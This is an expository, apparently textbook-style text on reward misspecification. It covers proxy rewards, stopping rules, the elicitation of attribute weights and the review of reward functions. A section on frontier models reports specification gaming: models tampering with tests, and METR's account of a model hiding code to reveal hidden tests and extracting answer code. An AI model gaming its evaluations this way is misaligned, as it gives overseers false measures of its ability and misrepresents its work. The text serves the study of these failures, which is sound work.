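Karwowski and colleagues used geometry to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a space, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which reward rises fastest. They measure the proxy's error as the angle between its direction and the true objective's, after removing the parts of each direction that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike.

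Suppose an agent starts inside the solid and improves the proxy by the steepest path. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, true reward also rises until the path meets a face of the solid. The agent can then raise the proxy only by moving along the face, and this change of direction, like any later one, may lower true reward.

An agent moving across a flat map towards a wall illustrates this. The proxy increases fastest to the east and the true objective to the north-east, 45 degrees away, so a one-unit step east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to true reward. When the agent reaches the wall, the result depends on the wall's slant.

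| One unit along the wall | Change in proxy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 east, 0.6 south | +0.8 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 east, 0.8 south | +0.6 | −0.14 |
| 0.6 east, 0.8 north | +0.6 | +0.99 |

The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, and Karwowski and colleagues used this to derive a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, training should stop once the gain per unit falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. For 45 degrees the threshold is 0.71, so the agent continues along the first wall and stops at the other two. At the wall slanting north, stopping gives up a large improvement. A designer who knows only the angle has to accept this loss, because the proxy rises by 0.6 per unit at both walls and the designer can't tell from it which way the true objective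 lies.

The researchers tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions, took the first as the true objective, and built ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the second. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The 19.3% figure comes from random proxies in worlds small enough to solve exactly, so it isn't an estimate of how often designers' own mistakes cause harm.

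The rule also needs a reliable upper bound on the angle. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumes, stopping early may give no protection. Where experts can judge the true reward at some expense, the designer can estimate the angle directly. In its review of related research, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work and that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among proposals to limit an agent's optimising power.

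### Nine faulty proxies in simulation

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of stronger optimisation in four simulations. In a traffic simulation, a learned policy controls some of the cars and models of human drivers control the rest. In an epidemic simulation that uses population data from Austin, Texas, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, it sets a patient's insulin dose every five minutes.

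The researchers trained agents on nine faulty proxies and scored them on the true reward. They measured optimisation power mainly by the size of the agents' neural networks, which they varied by factors of 100 to 10,000. The table gives their conclusions.

| Task | Kind of error | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
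| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Misweighting | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on movement | No | No |
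| Riverraid | Ontological | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell suddenly, when the network passed a certain size and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road, where the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learn to merge the cars they control, which slows the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stop those cars on the slip road. Most cars are on the motorway and no longer have to brake, so average speed rises. Average commuting time also rises, because the passengers on the slip road never reach their destinations.

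In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it did political damage that the proxy didn't measure. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost the patient more overall. In Riverraid with a shooting penalty, larger networks shot less, survived longer and scored more points, though some agents found a bug that held the plane still while the game continued.

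The other measures of optimisation power gave broadly similar results. Finer control of a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More virus testing in the epidemic had the same effect, though the drop in true reward was slight.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether harm occurred only with proxies that were weakly correlated with the true reward. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked. It was positive in most cases, including some in which stronger agents did harm, and it was usually lower after training than near the start. A designer who checks a proxy only against early runs can therefore overestimate how well it tracks the true reward. Designers also can't rely on trends from smaller agents to predict what happens after a sudden transition, so the researchers also tried automatic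 detectors of abnormal policies.

### Misweighting compared with a wrong measure

By these verdicts, only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered true reward, compared with four of the five others. This is weak evidence that getting a weight wrong is less dangerous than choosing the wrong measure or scope, because nine proxies are too few to rank the three kinds of error by danger. If the kind of error made no difference, a split at least this favourable to misweighting would still occur about one time in six. The result also depends on how large a weighting error the researchers built in and on how each proxy is classified. If leaving out political cost counts as giving it a weight of zero, the figures become two out of five for misweighting and three out of four for the rest. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites the three categories.

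Some of the paper's other results suggest that misweighting can do harm. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, true reward rose at first and then fell. The table reports no harm from misweighting in Riverraid because that result is based on network size. Separately, one of the researchers labelled policies from two traffic networks with misweighted proxies, and judged 7 of 10 problematic in one network and 9 of 12 in the other. The labels were based on comparisons between policies, so they don't establish how much harm the wrong weights caused.

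Misweighting does have one advantage in theory. Let C be the true weight on a collision and D the designer's lower one. Suppose the best option takes t minutes with collision probability p, and the van's choice takes t′ minutes with probability p′. The van chose the second option, so t′ + Dp′ is at most t + Dp. It follows that

loss of true utility ≤ (C − D) × (p′ − p).

The loss cannot exceed the error in the weight multiplied by the extra collision risk. For the van's choice of speed, this limit is 9 million minutes times 3 collisions per million trips, or 27 minutes, and the actual loss is 23 minutes. A stronger optimiser can increase the collision risk by finding more extreme options, but the error in the weight stays the same. A van that counts kilometres instead of minutes has no comparable limit unless its designer knows how far the two can diverge.

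The limit is little reassurance when a small error can add up over a long trajectory. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward, M, for reaching its goal but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere. A faulty proxy also gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends at a stage on the way to the goal. Waiting at that stage earns more on average than reaching the goal, so an agent that optimises the proxy never finishes the task.

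### Specification gaming in frontier models

Frontier language models have no written utility function, but developers train them with rewards that serve as proxies, and many of their tasks come with automatic tests. *SpecBench* (2026) reports high rates of specification gaming on Kernel-Bench, a set of programming tasks that reward faster code. Without countermeasures, GPT-5.1-Codex gamed the measure in 70.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 84.0%, though GPT-5.1-Codex showed larger average gaps between the measured score and the real one. The gap widened as the agents had more steps. Prompting the agents to review their own work cut the overall rate of gaming from 78.5% to about 60% under two settings and brought no improvement under two others.

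Wang and colleagues sort such behaviour into four levels. At the first and simplest, a model exaggerates features that tend to score well, such as length or flattery. At the second, it guesses an answer and invents reasoning to support it. At the third, it exploits the judge's blind spots, and at the fourth, it tampers with the tests and tools that produce the score. They expect behaviour to move towards the later levels as models become more capable, though this is a hypothesis rather than a measured trend.

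Optimising a proxy can raise it without improving the quality it stands for. In a small legal experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with a reward for surface features of legal writing and no penalty for refusing to commit to an answer. Under such a reward, a non-committal answer is the best policy. After training, the model's answers to 84 held-out questions contained more citations and jargon but were no more correct.

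Evidence about what causes this behaviour is weaker than evidence that it exists. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a related model with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey describes this as suggestive for one family of models and does not conclude that larger models generally game more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) did find a model-size threshold in its coding environment. Visible gaming appeared only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept. Similarly, the larger networks in the traffic simulation found strategies that smaller ones missed.

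Developers seldom publish how they trained a frontier model, so outsiders cannot isolate the effect of the rewards used. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore trained smaller open models directly on simple test environments, where the researchers could observe learning from start to finish. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same concern for proxies made of weighted checklists by comparing the training score with scores from stronger judges.

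Gaming can also spoil the measurement of a model's ability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

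METR normally treats cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the estimates under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

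The same runs produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The highest estimate is also far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR adds that the wording of the evaluation's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's account before publication.

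## Setting weights from people's judgements

The harm a misweighted utility function can do depends partly on the size of the error, so it matters how the designer chose the weights. C has to come from people, and decision analysts have developed several ways to elicit it.

The simplest method is direct rating, in which a person states how important each attribute is, for instance by dividing 100 points among them. In an example from Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), someone choosing a job may say that salary matters most, yet turn down a job that pays only 10 Finnish marks more and is otherwise worse. Saying that salary matters most doesn't establish how much of it the person would trade for other attributes, because it leaves out how much salary is at stake.

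### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks people to judge the importance of specific changes in each attribute. Suppose the van's operator cares about noise as well as time and collisions. The available routes take 24 to 30 minutes, lead to 1 to 3 collisions per million trips and pass 0 to 200 homes at night. The analyst asks the operator to imagine a route with the worst value on every attribute and say which attribute they would most like to change from worst to best. The operator picks collisions, so that change, or swing, gets 100 points. Relative to that, the operator gives 30 points to saving 6 minutes and 20 points to passing 200 fewer homes at night. Dividing each score by the total of 150 gives the weights.

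| Attribute | Worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million trips | 3 to 1 | 100 | 0.667 |
| Travel time | 30 to 24 minutes | 30 | 0.200 |
| Homes passed at night | 200 to 0 | 20 | 0.133 |

The analyst can now work out the exchange rates and read them back to the operator. If 6 minutes are worth 30 points, the 100 points for collisions are worth 20 minutes. The operator would then accept 20 extra minutes per trip to prevent 2 collisions per million trips, so C is 10 million minutes. The 20 points for noise are worth 4 minutes, or 1.2 seconds per home. An operator who finds either figure absurd can change the points.

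Each weight holds only for its range. With a weight of 0.3 on time, a minute is worth 0.05 if the scale spans 6 minutes and 0.005 if it spans 60. Suppose the designer adds an 84-minute detour to the list of routes and stretches the time scale to run from 24 to 84 minutes. The swing in time is now ten times as large, so its points should rise from 30 to 300. If they stay at 30, C jumps to 100 million minutes, even though people's judgements about collisions haven't changed.

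### Trade-off questions

The trade-off procedure, from Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, does not use points. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) describe its steps in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The analyst first fixes the worst and best value of each attribute. The person then ranks imaginary options that each have one attribute at its best and the rest at their worst. The attribute that is at its best in the top-ranked option is the most important. The analyst pairs this attribute with each of the others in turn, and the person adjusts the level of the most important attribute until two options seem equally good.

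The van's operator, for example, compares a route of 24 minutes and 3 collisions per million trips with a route of 30 minutes and x collisions. Both pass 200 homes. Suppose they seem equally good when x is 2.4. Going from 3 collisions to 2.4 covers 0.3 of the collision scale, so the weight on time is 0.3 times the weight on collisions, the same ratio as 30 points to 100. In general,

wₖ = w_B × v_B(x),

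where B is the most important attribute, k is the other one, and v_B(x) is the value of the adjusted level on B's scale from 0 to 1. With n attributes, n − 1 such equations and the rule that the weights add up to 1 are enough to find every weight.

### Pairwise comparison and the consistency ratio

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, the person compares two attributes at a time and states how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale up to 9. The answers fill a square table, and the weights are the table's principal eigenvector. With three attributes, the analyst can get the same result by multiplying the ratios in each row, taking the cube root and dividing each root by the sum of the roots. If the operator rates collisions 3 times as important as time, time 3 times as important as noise, and collisions 5 times as important as noise, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and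 0.10.

The first two answers imply that collisions are 9 times as important as noise, so the third conflicts with them. Saaty's consistency ratio measures the size of such conflicts:

consistency ratio = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

Here λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if all the answers are consistent with one another and is larger if they aren't. RI is the average of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for tables of random answers, about 0.58 for three attributes. By convention, analysts accept a ratio of up to 0.1. The operator's answers give 0.03. If the operator had said 2 instead of 5, the ratio would have been 0.22, and the analyst would have asked the operator to reconsider the answers.

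A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with each other, and an operator who ignores ranges can still get a ratio of zero.

### Failure to adjust for range

When the range of an attribute shrinks, its weight should shrink in the same proportion before the analyst rescales all the weights to add up to 1. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects experiments on whether people make this adjustment. Several of them measure the adjustment with an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none.

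Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and then changed the range of options. The students hardly changed their weights, and seemed to have had plausible ranges in mind from the start. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew. In von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), the index of range sensitivity ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

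The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer attributed the differences to people noticing ranges more when a task makes them compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another.

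Monat used an example to show that the remaining error can matter. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is the best on everything except price. Each scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, so the $200 between the cheapest and the most expensive car spans the whole price scale. The table applies Monat's weights for three degrees of adjustment.

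| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier still wins at 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, although $200 more would buy a much better car. This is an extreme case, and Monat accepts that incomplete adjustment often leaves the decision unchanged.

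Monat's remedy is a scale whose ends come from the person's experience rather than the options on offer. For televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200, the scale might run from $4,000 to $6,000, and the person would give ordinary importance weights. This works to the extent that the ends match the range the person has in mind. Monat doubts that anyone should combine such a scale with swing weighting, because the range would count twice. That objection seems mistaken, because if the swing question uses the same end points as the scale, the answer is the weight that the formula needs.

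### Splitting and equalising

The list of attributes also affects the weights. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) is a standard reference for the splitting bias, in which an attribute receives more weight once the analyst divides it into parts. Pöyhönen objected that the early studies averaged over large groups, which does not show how splitting affects any individual's weights. In a later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that splitting could raise or lower an attribute's weight and could also change the ranking of the attributes.

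Pöyhönen suggests that splitting an attribute changes the weights because people's numbers mostly express an order and are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, an operator might always give 100 points to the attribute ranked first, 70 to the second and 50 to the third. If time ranks first and safety second, safety has a weight of 70/170, or 0.41. If the analyst splits safety into injuries and damage, which rank second and third, safety's total weight rises to 120/220, or 0.55. If the analyst instead splits time into driving and waiting, and the operator now ranks safety first, driving second and waiting third, time's total weight falls from 0.59 to 0.55.

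In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs offered a different explanation, that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose the right weight for safety is 0.4 and a person adjusts only halfway from equal weights. If safety is one of two attributes, the person starts at 0.5 and gives it 0.45. If safety is split into two attributes, making three in all, its parts start at a combined 0.67 and end at 0.53. The same mechanism would account for the equalising bias, the tendency to give all attributes similar weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan examined this bias experimentally in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*.

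Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee weighted the attributes twice, once all together and once by dividing weight between groups of attributes and then within each group. The results supported the model, which can also estimate what the weights would have been without the bias.

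### The choice of reference attribute

Trade-off questions handle ranges best, but they have their own bias. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people in six European countries to weigh up apartments by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Each participant answered two sets of questions, one measuring the other attributes against the most important one and the second measuring them against the least important. Consistent answers would have given the same weights in both sets, but the average weights differed.

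| Attribute, as each person ranked them | Most important as reference | Least important as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In the earlier question about the van, the operator starts at 3 collisions and works down. Stopping at 2.6 instead of 2.4 would cut the weight on time, the middle attribute, from 0.3 to 0.2 of the weight on collisions and raise C from 10 million minutes to 15 million. When noise is the reference, the operator instead adjusts time to match it, and stopping too soon gives time too much weight.

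The averages differ modestly, but one participant's weight for the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two versions. Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and choosing the weights that best fit all the answers. In their experiment, this gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.299, between the two earlier values. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so this value is not necessarily more accurate.

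### Testing the answers

One way to check a set of weights for these biases before building it into an agent is to elicit the weights by two methods and compare the exchange rates they imply. Pöyhönen and colleagues compared five methods in an online experiment and found that they gave different weights, largely because people used only the numbers each method suggested.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that the weights are right if the methods tend to err in opposite directions. Swing weighting starts from the most important attribute, while SMART, a related rating method, starts from the least important. Rezaei and colleagues used both with university students choosing a mode of transport, and found different degrees of anchoring. But Sun and colleagues report that in tasks where researchers know the right weights, both methods give too much weight to minor attributes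 and too little to major ones. The two methods may therefore agree because they share this error.

The analyst can check the answers with less effort by asking redundant questions. The van's operator valued the collision swing at 100/30 times the time swing, and the time swing at 30/20 times the noise swing. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5, so the operator should value sparing 200 homes the same as preventing 0.4 collisions per million trips. If the operator, asked directly, says 1 collision per million trips, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The analyst can also look for cycles in the operator's preferences. No utility function fits an operator who prefers route A to route B, route B to the old road, and the old road to route A.

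Asking people the same questions a few weeks later, without showing them their first answers, indicates how much their answers vary by chance. It won't reveal a steady bias, since someone who ignored an attribute's range the first time will probably ignore it again. To detect such a bias, the analyst has to change the range or split an attribute, and see whether the weights change as they should. Ralph Keeney's list of common mistakes in value trade-offs includes ignoring ranges, skipping consistency checks, using poor measures and misunderstanding the decision.

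When a person's answers conflict, the analyst can point out the conflict and ask them to revise their answers. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, people who understood the method better showed less bias. Most participants in this research were students with no stake in the outcome, and Pöyhönen knew of no reports on whether the same biases occur in real decisions.

### Learning weights from comparisons

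People can also state which of two complete outcomes they prefer and leave the weights to an algorithm. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂)).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the larger the difference, the more reliably the person picks the better option. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes these probabilities, although it never changes the van's route. For example, if the better option leads by 1.4, it has an 80% chance of being chosen. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises the difference to 14 and makes that choice practically certain. The overall size of the weights therefore represents how consistently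 people choose.

Another method assumes that people make no mistakes and treats each answer as a constraint. If the operator prefers A to B, the utility of A must exceed that of B by at least a small margin. Because utility is a weighted sum, each constraint is linear in the weights, so a linear program can find weights that satisfy all of them.

If only time and collisions count, preferring A to B shows that C is above 3 million minutes. Suppose the operator also prefers a route of 12 minutes and 2 collisions per million trips to A. That route saves 18 minutes for one more collision per million trips, so C is below 18 million. A useful next question would have a break-even value inside this range, such as 10 million. A pair that breaks even at 25 million would add no information, because its ranking is the same for all the remaining values of C. If the operator's answers contradict each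 other, the program has no solution, so it also tests consistency. The Bradley-Terry model treats contradictions as noise and still produces weights.

### Learning from imagined trajectories

Algorithms that learn from comparisons usually need trajectories to compare, and collecting them can be slow or dangerous if the agent controls a car or an insulin pump. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) propose EARS, a method that uses invented trajectories instead.

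First, two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, work through a fixed series of prompts. They produce a short list of attributes, code to measure each one, and a guess at the lowest and highest totals each could reach over a trajectory. For a pandemic, the attributes might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. EARS then creates imagined trajectories by drawing a random total for each attribute from its range. It selects the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights still in contention, collects a preference for each pair, and fits the weights by one of the two techniques above. The trajectories in each pair differ on at most two attributes, which should make them easier to judge.

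The researchers tested EARS in the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations of Pan and colleagues, with two true reward functions for each, and compared it with asking a language model to write the reward function directly. In the experiment closest to practical use, both approaches received the same written description of the objective, and a language model supplied the preferences for EARS. One version of the description was what a careful stakeholder might write. The other was more detailed, because a language model had written it after seeing the true function's code. The scores below are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients averaged over three runs. The coefficient is 1 if the learned and true functions rank trajectories identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

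| True objective | Plausible description: direct request | Plausible description: EARS | Detailed description: direct request | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

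The largest gain was on the health-risk objective, where the direct request did badly with either description. Both approaches did well on average speed, which is a single attribute with no trade-off to learn. EARS was less successful on the two harder objectives. When the traffic function also rewarded safe distances between cars, EARS did worse than the direct request with the plausible description. With the detailed description, it scored only 0.20, against 0.17 for the direct request. For the pandemic function that included political cost, EARS scored 0.32 with the detailed description.

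In another experiment, the preferences came from the true reward function, with some random noise. With 2,000 preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic functions and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin functions. These scores may be too high. The true functions cannot score imagined trajectories, so the researchers used a stand-in fitted to the same 500 simulated trajectories they later used to test the results.

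No people took part in any of these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. EARS also assumes that a weighted sum is adequate and that the language model's list contains every attribute that matters. Further comparisons can correct a weight but can't reveal a missing attribute, because the imagined trajectories vary only in the listed attributes.

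### When stakeholders disagree

So far we have assumed one operator with one true C. Suppose instead that the van's customers put C at 1 million minutes and the residents along the route put it at 8 million. The break-even value between routes A and B is 3 million, so the customers want B and the residents want A, even though both groups' answers pass every consistency test.

If the analyst averages the two figures, the choice between A and B depends on the method of averaging. The arithmetic mean is 4.5 million minutes per collision, which selects A. If the analyst converts the figures to collisions per minute, averages those and converts back, the result is about 1.8 million, which selects B. The geometric mean, 2.8 million, also selects B.

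Pooling comparisons from two groups that disagree still involves a choice about how much each group's judgements count, but makes that choice harder to see. A linear program finds no weights that satisfy both groups. The Bradley-Terry model does return an answer, but it treats the disagreement between the groups as inconsistency in one person's judgements. If equal numbers from each group compare routes A and B, and the groups prefer opposite routes, the model rates the routes as equally good, although neither group thinks they are.

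Someone with authority must decide whose judgements count and how much, as the agencies that allocate donor organs do when they set official weights. Separate weights for each group at least show which choices depend on that decision. The choice between A and the old 28-minute road, where the break-even value is 500,000 minutes, does not depend on it, because the customers and the residents both choose A.

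## Reviewing a utility function before an agent runs on it

A utility function can be faulty even when its weights are well chosen, because the designer has to code them and often adds terms to help the agent learn. A reviewer can find many of these faults before anyone trains an agent, using a written copy of the function and some arithmetic. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for this purpose. Failing any of the first four shows that the function has a flaw, while failing any of the last four warns of a possible one.

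| Check | What the reviewer looks at | What counts as failure | What to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving instead of an outcome | The designer has no safe method or good argument to show that the terms are harmless | Remove the terms, or put them in a separate function and use a safe method | Flaw |
| 2. Order of preference | Pairs of trajectories that people agree how to rank | The function ranks a pair the other way round | Change the function to match | Flaw |
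| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point between a safe option and a gamble | The function tolerates more risk than people do | Change the utilities to match people's tolerance | Flaw |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits of trained agents | The function encourages the habit | Remove the encouragement | Flaw |
| 5. Missing attributes | A list of the outcomes that matter | The function leaves one out | Add it | Warning |
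| 6. Redundant attributes | Overlap between attributes | Two attributes measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap | Warning |
| 7. Trial and error | How the designer arrived at the function | The designer tuned it to make an agent perform better | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better or to tune separate hints | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | The written description of the task | It omits the reward function, the ending conditions, the discounting or the length of a time step | Write out the whole specification, with reasons | Warning |

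Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten of these in detail and wrote to the researchers for information that the publications left out.

### Shaping rewards

A shaping reward is a hint that the designer adds to the true reward to make learning easier. For example, a car rewarded only on arrival gets little guidance during a long drive, so designers may also reward good driving habits. The agent then optimises the sum of all its rewards, including the hints. Knox and colleagues therefore advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

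Knox's 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses the example of an agent that should reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. If every step gives a reward of −1, the agent maximises its total reward by arriving as soon as it can. If the designer instead gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the agent can get more reward by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving. A designer might also give −1 for each step that doesn't lead towards the goal. That works on the original grid, but it fails if someone moves the goal or the designer was wrong about which steps lead there.

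Of the 19 driving publications, 13 clearly used shaping rewards and another 2 arguably did. Some rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles. Others penalised them for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or not steering straight. The behaviour these rewards encourage is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

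Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail. None of the eight separated its hints from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the hints were safe. Only one, about a racing game, discussed a harmful side effect. The car was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, so it stayed there and missed the best line.

True attributes can discourage good behaviour too. For instance, a penalty for fuel use lowers the utility of accelerating out of danger. With the right weights, however, this penalty is tiny compared with the penalty for a collision, and any trade-off between true attributes that raises total utility is a real improvement. A reviewer can often recognise a hint by asking whether anyone would care about it if all the outcomes stayed the same. People care about the cost of fuel in itself, but few care how often a car changes lanes if it arrives just as safely,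 quickly and comfortably.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies two features that make a task vulnerable to even a small reward for the means to a goal. The agent can reach high-reward states only rarely, but it can often visit other states that are valuable mainly because of where they lead. Deliveries have both features, since a van arrives only once per trip but could spend all day near the destination.

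### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping is a way to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hint for moving from state s to state s′ as

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. With γ at 1, there is no discounting.

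Suppose the van has 20 kilometres to drive, its potential is minus the number of kilometres left, and γ is 1. The van gains 1 for every kilometre it gets closer and loses 1 for every kilometre it moves away, so driving in a circle adds nothing. Over a whole trip the potentials in between cancel, so the total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 wherever a trip can end, all trips from the same depot have the same total.

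| Trip | Hints on the way | Hint on the last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Stays parked until time runs out | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The hints on the last step are necessary, even though they give the van 10 for crashing. Without them, a crash would earn 10 more in hints than staying parked. With them, every trip gets the same total in hints, so the hints can't affect which trip scores highest. With discounting, the hints sum to minus the potential of the starting state, which is also the same for every trip from the depot.

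Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this guarantee in 1999. According to Knox, designers often overlook its assumptions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also proves that a potential-based term can reverse the ranking of two distributions of trajectories when the trajectories begin in different states, because the term's total depends on the starting state. A reviewer should therefore apply the other checks to the true reward alone.

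That is only possible if the designer has kept the hints in a separate function, as Knox recommends. The designer can then plot the total reward with and without hints during training. If the total with hints rises while the total without them falls, the agent is pursuing the hints at the expense of the task.

Hints in any other form don't have this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about reward functions written by a language model. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory scores higher. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending.

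### Ranking a crash against staying parked

People find it hard to put a utility on a single car trip but can often say which of two trips is better. If nearly everyone agrees on which is better and the function ranks them the other way, the function is wrong. Knox and colleagues compared a car whose trip goes well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone affected would rather the car stayed parked.

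Nine of the ten functions allowed this comparison. The tenth came from a task in which collisions seem to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher utility than staying parked. The table shows two of those seven, followed by the two functions that ranked the trips correctly.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
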